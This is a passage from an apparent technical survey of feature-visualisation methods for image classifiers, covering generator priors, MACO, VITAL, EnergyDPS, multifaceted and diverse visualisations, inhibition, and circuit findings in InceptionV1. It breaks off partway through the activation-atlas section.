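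A learned prior replaces hand-written rules with a model trained on real images. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used a generator that turns codes of 4,096 numbers into images. They trained it to reconstruct photographs from their codes, which came from a late layer of CaffeNet, an eight-layer classifier. Each reconstruction had to match the photograph in its pixels and in the features that CaffeNet computed from it. It also had to fool a discriminator, a network that learned to tell generated images from real ones.

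To visualise a neuron, the program searches for the code y that maximises

a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

with λ = 0.005. The gradient runs from the neuron back through the image and the generator to the code, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. The program also keeps each number in the code between zero and three standard deviations of its usual range. One change to the code can alter the whole picture coherently, and many of the results look almost like photographs. Codes from earlier, convolutional layers worked less well and tended to produce repeated fragments.

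Image quality depends on how well the generator matches the network under study. The generator worked well for a scene classifier with CaffeNet's design, although the generator had never been trained on those scene images. It worked less well for GoogLeNet, and worse still for ResNet-50. The team also selected settings by how good the images looked, and found no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognisable its image was. A clear image is therefore not evidence that the search found an input that strongly activates the neuron.

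The main difficulty is telling the generator's contribution to an image from the neuron's. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if the image for "lawn mower" contains grass, the neuron has probably learned to respond to grass. But a generator trained on photographs of mowers on lawns may add grass even if the neuron doesn't respond to it. In either case, the measured activation shows that the whole image excites the neuron, but not which parts of the image are needed.

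The team tested this by training three new networks, each on the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes plus 1,000 copies of those classes with altered images. To alter the images, they cut them into quarters and rearranged the pieces for the first network, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the images for the third. They then visualised all three networks with the same generator, which had learned only from normal photographs. Neurons for the ordinary classes mostly produced coherent, naturally coloured, sharp pictures, while neurons for the altered classes produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail.

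In a further test, they took five classes, such as "school bus", whose generated images had not shown a whole object in a standard view. They moved the few standard photographs in each class into a separate new class and trained a new network. Its generated images for the new classes did show whole buses and standing dogs. Overall structure, colour and sharpness therefore come at least partly from the neuron. Neither test rules out that the generator adds smaller details or familiar backgrounds, and the evidence comes from class outputs, for which the researchers already knew what to expect.

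Different starting points also led to nearly the same picture. For the thistle-like cardoon, almost every image was a close-up of one plant against a green background. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, treated the problem as one of drawing random samples instead of finding a single maximum. Each step has the form

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(y|x)/∂x + noise

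The first term moves the image towards one that is more probable as a natural image. The second moves it towards one that the classifier assigns to class y with more confidence, and the noise keeps the search from settling in one place. Several older methods are special cases of this formula. Unregularised optimisation sets ε₁ and the noise to zero. A squared-length penalty assumes that images follow a bell curve around the average image, so an image's probability depends only on its distance from the average.

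Nobody can write down p(x) for natural images, but the step needs only the gradient of its logarithm. A denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise from an image, provides an estimate. If R(x) is the cleaned-up image and σ² is the variance of the noise used in training, then

∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (R(x) − x)/σ²

so the correction that the denoiser makes points towards more natural images. Applied directly to pixels, this prior modelled photographs badly and the samples changed slowly. It worked much better on the generator's codes, and the pictures for cardoon then showed plants from varied distances and angles. The strength of the prior matters, because a large ε₁ made the samples generic instead of typical of their class. The prior was not foolproof either. When the team replaced the classifier with a network that writes captions, some samples were unrecognisable and still received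 high scores.

### Networks trained on adversarial examples

A different approach is to change the network instead of the search. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that minimise the worst error an attacker can cause with a small change δ:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

L is the training error for image x with label y, and δ is a change to the image whose size must stay below a fixed limit. During training, a program finds a δ that raises L for each image, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly.

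In the weighted sum of 150,000 pixels, an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.01 can shift the total by 15, and larger weights allow a larger shift. Adversarial training penalises any weight that helps the attacker more than it helps the network answer correctly. This discourages the network from using faint patterns spread over thousands of pixels, so it has to rely on features that only a large, visible change can add or remove. The gradient then points towards those features, so even plain gradient ascent produces them.

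*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports that adversarially trained networks give readable images without regularisation or later clean-up, and that these images are easier to understand than those from ordinary networks with regularisation. The paper describes adversarial training as a way of building a human prior into the features. Adversarial training does not help a researcher understand an existing network trained in the usual way, because it produces a different network, whose images reveal little about the features of the original.

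### MACO: natural frequencies by construction

The effects of a learned prior on the image are hard to separate from those of the neuron, but the simpler constraints stopped working as networks grew. Fel and colleagues report that the Fourier method of *Feature Visualization* fails on modern networks, however many random transformations it uses. They suspect that slowing the high frequencies is no longer enough, because these eventually build up and cover the image.

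Their method, MACO (magnitude-constrained optimisation), removes the choice altogether. Each Fourier coefficient has a magnitude r, the strength of the wave, and a phase φ, which determines where its crests lie. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet photographs and lets the program change only the phases:

φ* = argmax over φ of E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))))], where r is the average of |F(x)| over photographs x

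Fel and colleagues chose this split because people recognise objects mainly by phase. An edge, for example, appears where the crests of many waves line up. MACO has no penalty weight λ to tune, and the image keeps the frequency content of an average photograph throughout the optimisation. The only transformations are random crops and added noise. MACO also sums the gradients over all steps to find the regions that mattered to the optimisation, and makes the rest of the image transparent.

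The comparison used images for 500 ImageNet classes made with each method. One score was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images in another network's features, with lower scores being better. For the vision transformer, MACO scored 241.68 and the Fourier method 257.81. For ResNetV2, a deep convolutional network, the gap was smaller, with MACO at 312.66 and the Fourier method at 318.15. The clearest difference was in how often six other classifiers recognised the intended class. For ResNetV2, they recognised it in 82% to 97% of the MACO images, depending on the classifier, and in 20% to 64% of the Fourier images.

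The more natural images activated the network less. Leaving out MACO's random crops and noise raised the average class score from 5.05 to 11.7 but worsened the FID from 208.1 to 324.5. A neuron may also respond to a texture with an unusual mix of frequencies, which MACO cannot show because it fixes their magnitudes. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may have to depart from the natural spectrum, and that realism does not make an image a good explanation.

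A natural spectrum also doesn't help if the neurons are a poor choice of target. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* used MACO to make images for the six neurons that contributed most to a prediction, then tested whether the images preserved the information behind it. Top-1 accuracy on this test was 92% for ResNet-50 but only 11% for a vision transformer. When the targets were features from a sparse autoencoder instead, the transformer's accuracy rose to 99%.

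### VITAL: matching the activations of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces activation maximisation with a search for an image whose activations in several layers of the network are distributed like those of reference images. The reference images are either photographs of a class or the image patches that most activate an inner neuron. This objective discourages the repetition that maximisation tends to produce, because a picture filled with forty dog faces would contain far more high activations than any real photograph.

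The program compares the activations by rank. Suppose a channel has the activations 5, 0 and 3 at three positions of the generated image, and 1, 4 and 2 in the reference. The highest generated value is paired with the highest reference value, the next with the next, and so on. The targets are therefore 4, 1 and 2 in the generated image's own order, and the average squared difference is (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1. The full objective to minimise is

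L(x) = Σ over layers of (1/n) Σᵢ (zᵢ − zᵢʳ)² + α₁TV(x) + α₂‖x‖

where zᵢ is an activation of the generated image, zᵢʳ the reference value of the same rank, n the number of activations, and α₁ and α₂ the weights of two familiar penalties. With several reference images, the program first averages their sorted values. Because only ranks matter, an object can appear anywhere in the picture.

Matching alone would also copy irrelevant backgrounds. If a neuron detects beaks and most reference patches show birds on grass, the channels that respond to grass will be active too. For inner neurons, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score from an attribution method, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the neuron being visualised. This removes the grass if it contributed nothing.

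Görgün and colleagues compared the methods on several networks. The results for ResNet-50 include DeepInversion, an earlier method that raises the class score while matching stored feature statistics. The last column gives the accuracy of CLIP, a separate network trained on images and their captions.

| Images | Recognised by ResNet-50 | FID | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | – | 69.11% |
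| Fourier method | 21.30% | 422.44 | 6.73% |
| MACO | 29.43% | 360.74 | 12.87% |
| DeepInversion | 100.00% | 35.76 | 29.90% |
| VITAL | 99.90% | 58.79 | 66.62% |

CLIP recognised VITAL's images almost as often as it recognised photographs, which is the strongest evidence here because CLIP was not used to make them. The FID is weaker evidence because it favours VITAL and DeepInversion, which both directly match the kind of feature statistics it is based on. DeepInversion had the better FID on ResNet-50 and DenseNet121. Fel and colleagues computed their FID with features from a different network, so the figures in the two papers are not comparable.

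VITAL took about 40 seconds per class image and two to three minutes for an inner neuron, while MACO took 23 to 28 seconds per class image. Like the other methods, VITAL had trouble with complex spatial arrangements. It also depends on its reference images in a way that MACO does not. If they all show one kind of input, the generated image will too, and it cannot show a response to anything absent from them. In this respect VITAL is closer to dataset search than to the original idea of activation maximisation.

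### EnergyDPS: sampling instead of maximising

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that every regulariser is an implicit, and usually bad, model of natural images. The image that maximises s(x) − λR(x), where s is the activation, R the regulariser and λ its weight, is the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)), in which exp(−λR(x)) acts as the prior. If R is total variation, this prior gives a blank wall a higher probability than a lawn, which biases the result towards smooth images.

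They also object to looking for the single most probable image, because in many dimensions it can be nothing like a typical image. Suppose 150,000 numbers each independently follow a standard bell curve. The most probable list is all zeros, but a random draw is almost always about 390 away from it.

They ask instead how the distribution of natural images, p, would have to change for the average activation to reach a chosen level m. Of all distributions q that reach it, they take the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p), a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The solution is

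q(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z

where β depends on m, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose 1% of natural images activate a feature at 5 and the rest at 0. With β = 1, the active images gain a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and make up 60% of q. With β = 2 they make up more than 99%. Dataset search corresponds to a sharp cut-off that discards everything below a threshold. At the same average activation, it can never be closer to p than the smooth weighting is. In a two-dimensional test problem with an average score of 7, the sharp cut-off lay 0.62 from p on a scale from 0 to 1, and the smooth weighting 0.51.

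The formula closely resembles the one behind Plug and Play networks, with exp(βs(x)) in place of the classifier's probability. The main practical change is a much better prior. EnergyDPS (energy-guided diffusion posterior sampling) uses a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the program estimates the finished image, computes how the noisy image should change to raise s for that estimate, and shifts the noisy image slightly in that direction.

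Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with MACO and DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model through its text prompt. They used 100 random features of the vision model DINOv3, taken from a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder. They set each method to reach a similar activation, and the averages were 16.20 for EnergyDPS, 16.51 for MACO and 15.34 for DiffExplainer. On QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, EnergyDPS scored 0.579, MACO 0.423 and DiffExplainer 0.326. On a second measure, NRQM, EnergyDPS was well ahead of MACO (6.78 against 4.49) but almost equal to DiffExplainer (6.75).

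Images that look like good photographs score well on these measures, and a diffusion model produces such images whatever the feature is. Matching the images so that each excites the feature about equally makes the comparison fairer, but it does not show which parts of an image excite the feature. Sampling is also slower and needs more memory than optimisation. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may favour plausible scenes and leave out unnatural patterns that the model uses.

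## How much of a neuron's behaviour does one extreme image show?

Suppose a unit compares its input with two patterns and outputs the better of the two matches. With two pixels and the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), its activation is

a(x) = max(x₁, x₂)

The input again has a length of at most 1. The gradient is (1, 0) wherever x₁ is larger and (0, 1) wherever x₂ is larger, so a search that starts at (0.3, 0.2) raises only x₁ and ends at (1, 0), where the activation reaches its maximum of 1. The input (0, 1) activates the unit just as strongly, but the search does not reveal it. More steps or a better regulariser would not help, because the search has already found a maximum.

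The visibly different kinds of input that activate the same neuron are called its facets. A neuron for "grocery store", for example, has to respond both to shelves of fruit and to a shopfront seen from the car park. In some neurons the facets have no apparent connection, which raises the separate question of whether a neuron stands for one thing.

If a unit instead adds its matches, as in a(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), the best input is about (0.71, 0.71), with an activation of 1.41. This blend of both patterns may resemble nothing in the data. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) report in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that, in real networks, the optimised image either shows one facet or mixes several into nonsense. They suspect that the outcome depends on whether the detectors for the different facets inhibit one another.

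Half of all random starts would lead to the toy unit's second pattern. With real neurons, different starts often lead to much the same image, as Nguyen and colleagues note in their survey. Researchers have therefore looked for more deliberate ways to find the other facets.

### Starting from clusters of photographs

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, changed the starting image. To visualise a class output of CaffeNet, they did the following:

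1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network and record the 4,096 activations of its second-to-last layer for each.
2. Compress each list to 50 numbers, and then to a point on a two-dimensional map that places photographs with similar activations close together.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. In each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest the centre, pixel by pixel.
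5. Start activation maximisation from each of these blurry averages instead of from noise.

For neurons inside the network, they clustered the 1,000 images that activated the neuron most, out of 50,000.

Images for the "bell pepper" output showed a single red pepper on white, a group of red peppers, and green peppers on the plant. Those for "movie theater" showed rows of seats and the outside of the building by day and by night. Some of the "grocery store" images were mostly fruit, and the network assigned higher confidence to "custard apple" or "fig" than to "grocery store" for them. Neurons in the first two layers had no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, the facets grew more varied, at first in pose and colour and later in the number and type of objects.

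The starting image supplies colours and a rough layout, so part of each facet may come from that image rather than from the neuron. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by starting from blends of two photographs from different clusters. The search usually produced one facet or the other rather than a hybrid, which suggests that the neuron's response has separate peaks, like those of the toy unit. The search also changed details, such as the number of ostriches.

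Sometimes the starting image made no difference to the result. Searches that started from a stuffed or cut-open pepper produced a whole pepper. The neuron may never have learned to respond to stuffing, or the search may reach whole peppers from a wider range of starting images. For one hidden neuron, starting from a photocopier and starting from a truck both produced a yellow dog. A facet's absence from the results is therefore weak evidence that the neuron doesn't respond to it. The researcher also has to choose the number of clusters by hand.

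*Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) argues that methods based on starting points or random sampling underestimate the diversity of even fairly low-level units. It recommends describing a unit by the whole set of images that strongly activate it, because these show which changes the unit tolerates.

### Optimising several images to differ

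*Feature Visualization* optimises several images at once and rewards them for differing from one another. Comparing pixels would be a poor way to measure the difference, because shifting a picture slightly changes most of its pixels. The article instead borrows a measure from style transfer, a technique for repainting one picture in the style of another. For each image, the program computes a Gram matrix from the activations of one layer:

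Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵤᵥᵢ · aᵤᵥⱼ

The sum runs over all positions (u, v), so Gᵢⱼ is large if channels i and j tend to be active in the same places, wherever those places are. If gₘ is the Gram matrix of image m written out as one long list, the diversity term is

C = − Σₘ Σₙ≠ₘ (gₘ · gₙ) / (‖gₘ‖ ‖gₙ‖)

Each fraction is the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The program maximises C together with the usual activations for all the images.

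Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions. In image A, both channels have activation 1 at the left position and 0 at the right, so g = (1, 1, 1, 1). Moving this pattern to the right leaves g unchanged, so the similarity is 1 and the move doesn't improve the term. In image B, one channel is active on the left and the other on the right, so g = (1, 0, 0, 1) and the similarity to A is 2/(2 × √2), or about 0.71. The term therefore favours new combinations of features over new positions.

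The article's example is unit 143 of mixed4a in InceptionV1, which appears to respond to the texture of fur. Its ordinary optimised image contains eyes and only downward-curving edges, which could suggest that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. The images made with the diversity term all had the fur texture, but some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards. Dataset examples broadly confirmed that the neuron responds to this texture, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The method also showed that a neuron in a higher layer (mixed5a, unit 9) responds to several kinds of ball.

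Optimising the images to differ from one another can also add features unrelated to the neuron, such as eyes in the article's example. An extra feature in one image is therefore weak evidence that the neuron responds to it. The absence of a feature is more informative, because an image that strongly activates the neuron without eyes shows that eyes aren't necessary. The differences may also be unnatural. The images for the ball neuron did not separate footballs cleanly from golf balls or tennis balls, as clusters of photographs might have done.

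### Steering towards a chosen kind of image

Goh and colleagues needed a more directed method for CLIP, because its neurons respond to unusually varied inputs. One neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man, to comic-book drawings of him and to the written word "spider". Their method, faceted feature visualisation, lets the researcher choose a theme, such as faces, text or architecture. They collect images with that theme and train a linear classifier to tell them from ordinary images, using the activations of a lower layer. The program then maximises

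f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

where g(x) is the list of lower-layer activations, f computes the neuron's activation from them, and w holds the classifier's weights. The first term is ordinary activation maximisation. The second rewards lower-layer activity that is typical of the theme, but only to the extent that it also excites the neuron.

Suppose two lower-layer activations, both typical of faces, are 2 and 3, and each has a weight of 1. If the neuron's activation rises by 0.5 for each unit of the first and does not depend on the second, the second term is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0 = 1. A simpler version, wᵀg(x), would be 2 + 3 = 5, and the program could raise it by adding facial features that do not affect the neuron. Goh and colleagues tried the simpler version and got much worse images.

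The images for CLIP's emotion neurons showed smiles, tears or wide-eyed shock when faces were the theme. Such an image shows what kind of face activates the neuron, but not how much the neuron relies on faces. The method also can't reveal facets that researchers don't think to specify.

### Moderate activations

All three methods search for inputs that activate the neuron very strongly. Most natural inputs activate it much more weakly, but these weaker activations also affect the network's output. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much they matter in ResNet-50. They set one channel at a time to zero and recorded how this changed accuracy and error on each of 50,000 ImageNet images. They then ranked the images by how strongly each one activated the channel and added up the sizes of the changes, whether helpful or harmful.

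| Most activating images included | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last group of layers | Share of effect, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

Each of the top 100 images matters seven or eight times as much as an average one, but together they account for only 1.5% of the total. This is a problem only if a neuron responds to different things at lower activations, and in some neurons the response barely changes. Neuron 140 in the last group of layers responds to birds throughout, although the types of bird vary with the activation. Neuron 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing but at lower activations to dog-like animals, which an image that maximises the neuron would not show.

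Goh and colleagues found a similar change in a CLIP neuron that responds to East Africa. They took images from every level of activation, and a person sorted more than 400 of them into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The highest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Moderate activations, which are far more common, mostly reflected the ethnicity of the people shown. This may be because a flag is rare but strong evidence of a region, while almost any picture of people provides weak evidence. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports a related effect in language models, where suppressing a neuron only within a certain range of activations removed a target concept with less damage to other concepts than switching the neuron off.

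Stopping gradient ascent halfway produces an image that activates the neuron moderately, but this image is a faint version of the maximising one, not a typical input at that activation level. Dataset examples are better for showing typical inputs because they can come from any part of the activation range.

### Inputs that suppress a neuron

Researchers can also look for the input that activates a neuron least. For the two-weight neuron, this input was the exact reverse of the maximising one, and the first layer of InceptionV1 behaves similarly. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, found that if a first-layer feature responds to orange above black, black above orange inhibits it most. In late layers such as mixed5a, the photographs that most excited and most inhibited a feature seemed unrelated. In an experiment with 15 features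 from each of three layers, people learned to predict the inhibiting images from the exciting ones in the first layer, but not in the later two.

It is also unclear what a very negative value means, since the ReLU turns it into zero. Hamblin and colleagues argue that training produces negative weights to stop images from activating the neuron by mistake, not to make some images score −50 instead of −1. Suppose a duck's yellow bill adds 6 to a banana detector's sum. Without negative weights, the neuron would respond to the duck. If the feathers and eyes subtract 7, the total is −1 and the neuron stays at zero.

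Hamblin and colleagues looked for "maximally tense" images, which strongly excite and inhibit a neuron at once. To find them, they multiplied each activation in an earlier layer by the neuron's gradient with respect to it, then added up the positive and negative products separately. For one curve detector (mixed3b, unit 379), the most inhibiting images contained curves of the opposite orientation. Some of the tense images had an exciting curve in one place and an inhibiting curve in another.

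The approach worked less well in deep layers, where the same photographs were tense for many neurons. Hamblin and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the inhibition there only cancels interference between unrelated features that share the same neurons. In CLIP, however, Goh and colleagues could often make sense of negative values before the ReLU. For example, a neuron that responded to words about mental illness had its most negative values for exercise, sport and music events. They were judging selected neurons, so their result does not contradict the finding for InceptionV1.

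Many neurons in the brain fire at a steady rate even when the animal sees a blank screen, so an image can lower their firing rate as well as raise it. In their normal range, they have no equivalent of the ReLU's flat region. Karantzas and colleagues, whose models of macaque neurons had revealed separate exciting and suppressing features, found this kind of graded response in 168 of the 205 V4 neurons they could model well. The images that most suppressed such a neuron resembled one another about as closely as the images that most excited it. On average, an image's similarity to both extremes explained 23% of the variation in the neuron's predicted response. Replacing the images at either extreme with random ones made the predictions worse. For more selective neurons, which were nearly silent for most images, only similarity to the exciting extreme improved the predictions.

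*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) argues that the most activating images alone would capture only half of the axis along which neurons with graded responses operate. The evidence comes mainly from models, but recorded neurons did tend to fire below baseline for the test photographs that the models ranked lowest. Karantzas and colleagues found the same pattern in mice. They saw no consistent relationship between a neuron's exciting and suppressing features, so researchers cannot infer one from the other.

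## What have these images shown about how convolutional networks represent pictures?

One image gives only a partial account of one neuron, but comparing the images that *Feature Visualization* published for all the channels in InceptionV1's nine modules shows how the network's responses change with depth. Google's announcement of *Feature Visualization* describes a progression from edges to textures, patterns, parts of objects and finally objects. (Researchers often call a whole channel a neuron.)

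| Layer | What many of the images show | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Edges and colour contrasts | Light-to-dark edges at one angle |
| mixed3a, mixed3b | Small textures and shapes | Curves, fine or coarse textures |
| mixed4a | More complex patterns, some parts of objects | Dog eyes, bookshelves, fur (unit 143) |
| mixed4b | Parts of objects, some with surroundings | Billiard balls, trees between sky and ground |
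| mixed4c | Objects and small scenes | Wheels, palm trees, dogs on leashes |
| mixed4d | Particular kinds of animal or object | Dog snouts, snake heads, restaurant dishes |
| mixed4e | Particular species, complex textures | Turtle shells, cat fur, sombreros |
| mixed5a | Specific objects, in less readable images | Balls (unit 9), candles, traffic lights |
| mixed5b | Mostly collages with no clear subject | – |

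Part of this progression comes from the network's design, because receptive fields grow with depth. Complexity rises sharply at mixed4a, just after a pooling step. But even with wide receptive fields, some neurons in mixed4e respond to textures, such as those of ice cream, bread and cauliflower, rather than to objects.

Neurons in later layers also tend to group things by appearance rather than meaning. One neuron in mixed4e responds to sombreros and satellite dishes, and another to turtle shells and fretted instruments. Appearance does not explain every combination, since unit 55 in the same layer responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

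In mixed5b, the last module, single neurons no longer seem to correspond to meaningful ideas. This is surprising because the network computes the class scores as weighted sums of that module's averaged activations, so the module must contain the information that separates the classes. Presumably the information is spread across many neurons, and an image for one neuron shows only a fragment of it.

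### A catalogue of the early layers

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a catalogue of the first five layers of InceptionV1, which contain 1,056 channels. They used optimised images, dataset examples and the weights that connect each channel to its neighbours to sort the channels into families. The channels in a family respond to the same thing at different angles, sizes or colours.

About 85% of the 64 channels in the first layer belong to two families, according to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter article on the catalogue. One family, Gabor filters, responds to edges or fine stripes at a particular angle, and the other responds to contrasts between colours.

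Gabor filters usually come in pairs with opposite weights, and the 64 channels of the second layer put these pairs to use. Suppose an edge that is bright on the left gives a filter a sum of z = 3. An edge that is bright on the right gives −3, which the ReLU turns into zero, but the opposite filter gives 3 for that edge. A neuron with a weight of 1 on both filters computes

max(0, z) + max(0, −z) = |z|

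and has an activation of 3 for either edge. The catalogue calls such neurons "complex Gabor" detectors, after the complex cells of the visual cortex, which also tolerate this kind of change.

About a quarter of the 192 channels in the third layer respond to lines longer than a single Gabor filter covers. Others respond to tiny curves and corners, and one responds to a very small circle. The optimised images show the curves as chains of short, straight Gabor segments, which matches how the weights combine the earlier filters.

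The fourth layer, mixed3a, has 256 channels and more varied families of neurons, including detectors for curves, triangles, small circles and eyes. One family responds to the absence of colour. Nearly all the large weights of these neurons are negative and connect to colour detectors. For example, a neuron with a bias of 1 and a weight of −1 on each colour detector would have an activation of 1 for a grey patch and 0 once the colour activations add up to 1 or more.

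By mixed3b, a layer with 480 channels, the neurons fall into more than a dozen families. These include detectors for object boundaries, spirals and very small heads. Some neurons respond to places where fur parts in two directions, probably because ImageNet contains so many dogs.

The families depend on the researchers' judgement. The team studied some neurons at length and others for only a few minutes, and described many of the families as categories of convenience. Many neurons in mixed3b fitted none of the families. These often responded to some part of an animal's body along with many other things.

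The catalogue is incomplete even where researchers have examined every neuron, because sorting by neuron can also miss features that no single neuron represents. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same early layers and found further curve detectors outside the known family. It also found that some neurons that had made no sense individually contribute to interpretable features.

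### High-low frequency detectors

Most families of neurons in the early layers are unsurprising, since a vision system needs to detect edges and curves. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family that the researchers did not expect. Fifteen neurons in mixed3a, about 6% of the layer, respond when one side of their receptive field contains fine detail and the other contains only gradual changes.

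The optimised images for these neurons show a busy pattern next to a smooth area, even when a diversity term makes the images differ from one another. Among ImageNet photographs, unit 136 responded strongly to the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head and to the mesh of a microphone, both against a blurred background. It also responded where the brushed metal of a music player met its shiny screen. These neurons therefore detect a change in the scale of texture, whether or not an object ends there.

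The weights show how they do it. Most of the strong connections come from two groups of neurons in the previous layer, one that responds to fine textures and one that responds to coarse ones. All the detectors use the same two groups and differ in where they place the positive and negative weights. A simplified detector for fine texture on the left computes

z = (Hₗ − Lₗ) + (Lᵣ − Hᵣ)

where H is the activation of the fine-texture group, L that of the coarse-texture group, and the subscripts stand for left and right. Feathers on the left and a blurred background on the right give Hₗ = 1 and Lᵣ = 1, with the other two values at zero, so z = 2. Feathers on both sides give 1 − 1 = 0. A blurred left side and feathers on the right give −2, and a different member of the family responds to that arrangement.

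The team checked this with artificial images, varying the angle of the dividing line and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each neuron responded only to a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered the full circle.

In the next layer, the detectors mainly help to find the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the strongest overall weights from this family, eight help detect boundaries. For example, unit 345 responds to vertical boundaries. It has positive weights both on detectors for fine texture on the left and on those for fine texture on the right, and combines them with evidence from edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. Using texture this way makes sense for photographs, because a camera focused on its subject often blurs the background. Other neurons have negative weights on the same detectors, so they respond more to unbroken regions.

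### Dog heads facing left and right

ImageNet's categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog, so the network has many neurons for dogs. One responds to a dog's head at almost any angle. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report their surprise that it does this in a more orderly way than by adding up evidence for eyes, fur and a snout wherever they appear.

Over three layers, one set of neurons responds to heads facing left and a mirrored set to heads facing right. Each set has negative weights on the other. A later neuron has positive weights on both sets, so it responds to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

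The negative weights make the arrangement stricter than a simple sum. Suppose the evidence for each direction is l and r, and each side subtracts the evidence for the other. The final neuron then computes

max(0, l − r) + max(0, r − l)

A head that clearly faces left (l = 1, r = 0) or right (l = 0, r = 1) gives 1. A jumble of parts with equal evidence for both directions (l = 1, r = 1) gives 0. The real circuit is less clear-cut, but Olah and colleagues note that it behaves partly like this "exclusive or".

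Neurons that respond to a head with a neck are also sensitive to position, with positive weights for the head only on the correct side. At the final step, the weights for the two directions extend from the centre to opposite sides, so the snouts meet at the same point. The optimised image for the final neuron shows a dog with an impossible shape, as one would expect if the search combined two facets. The image alone would not have revealed the separate pathways.

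The evidence for this circuit comes mostly from reading the weights. Other connections reach the final neurons without passing through the two pathways. *Zoom In* left testing the explanation by editing the weights to later work.

### Do the same features form in other networks?

Olah and colleagues propose that similar features and circuits form across networks and tasks, a claim they call universality. If they are right, a catalogue of InceptionV1's features would also help explain other networks. They describe the claim as speculative and their evidence as anecdotal. They found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 and in three classifiers with different designs, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet.

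Similar responses do not prove that two networks have learned the same feature. For example, a fur texture detector in one network and a dog body detector in another would respond to many of the same photographs. Olah and colleagues therefore want to see matching features over several layers of each network, connected by matching weights.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* comes closest to meeting this standard. The detectors appeared about 29% of the way through AlexNet and ResNetV2-50, and about 33% of the way through InceptionV1 and InceptionV4. The paper also examined the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and in all three the detectors combined a fine-texture component and a coarse-texture component, with nearly opposite weights on each side. The resemblance between the images is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

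However, this evidence covers only one family of features in the early layers. All these networks learned from photographs, which share edges, curves and blurred backgrounds whatever their subject. Features that respond to these may recur across networks for that reason, while deeper features depend more on what the network has to recognise.

There is also some evidence that networks differ. Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models*, compared more than 150 vision models and found that the more advanced ones relied more on low frequencies. Two networks could therefore both contain detectors for fine texture but depend on them to different degrees. In CLIP, Goh and colleagues found neurons for particular famous people, but the people varied between versions of the network. Donald Trump was the only person they found a neuron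 for in every version. They think that who gets a neuron depends partly on chance, as well as on how often a person appears in the training data and how strongly people react to them.

Brains might offer a further test. Neuroscientists have reported curve detectors in animals, but researchers had expected to find those. Olah and colleagues would count it as extremely strong evidence if a feature first seen in artificial networks led neuroscientists to discover an unknown counterpart in a brain. Some neuroscientists have suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

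### Activation atlases

A photograph activates many neurons at once, and images of single neurons do not show which combinations are common. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, compare neurons to letters of the alphabet and their common combinations to words. An activation atlas is a map of these combinations for one layer. To make one for mixed4c, they did the following:

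1. Run a million ImageNet photographs through the network. For each, record the activations of all 512 channels at one random position away from the border.
2. Place the million lists of activations on a two-dimensional map, using a program called UMAP that puts similar lists close together.
3. Lay a grid over the map and average the lists in each cell.
4. Optimise an image for each average, and display the images in their places on the grid.

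In the last step, the program maximises

(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

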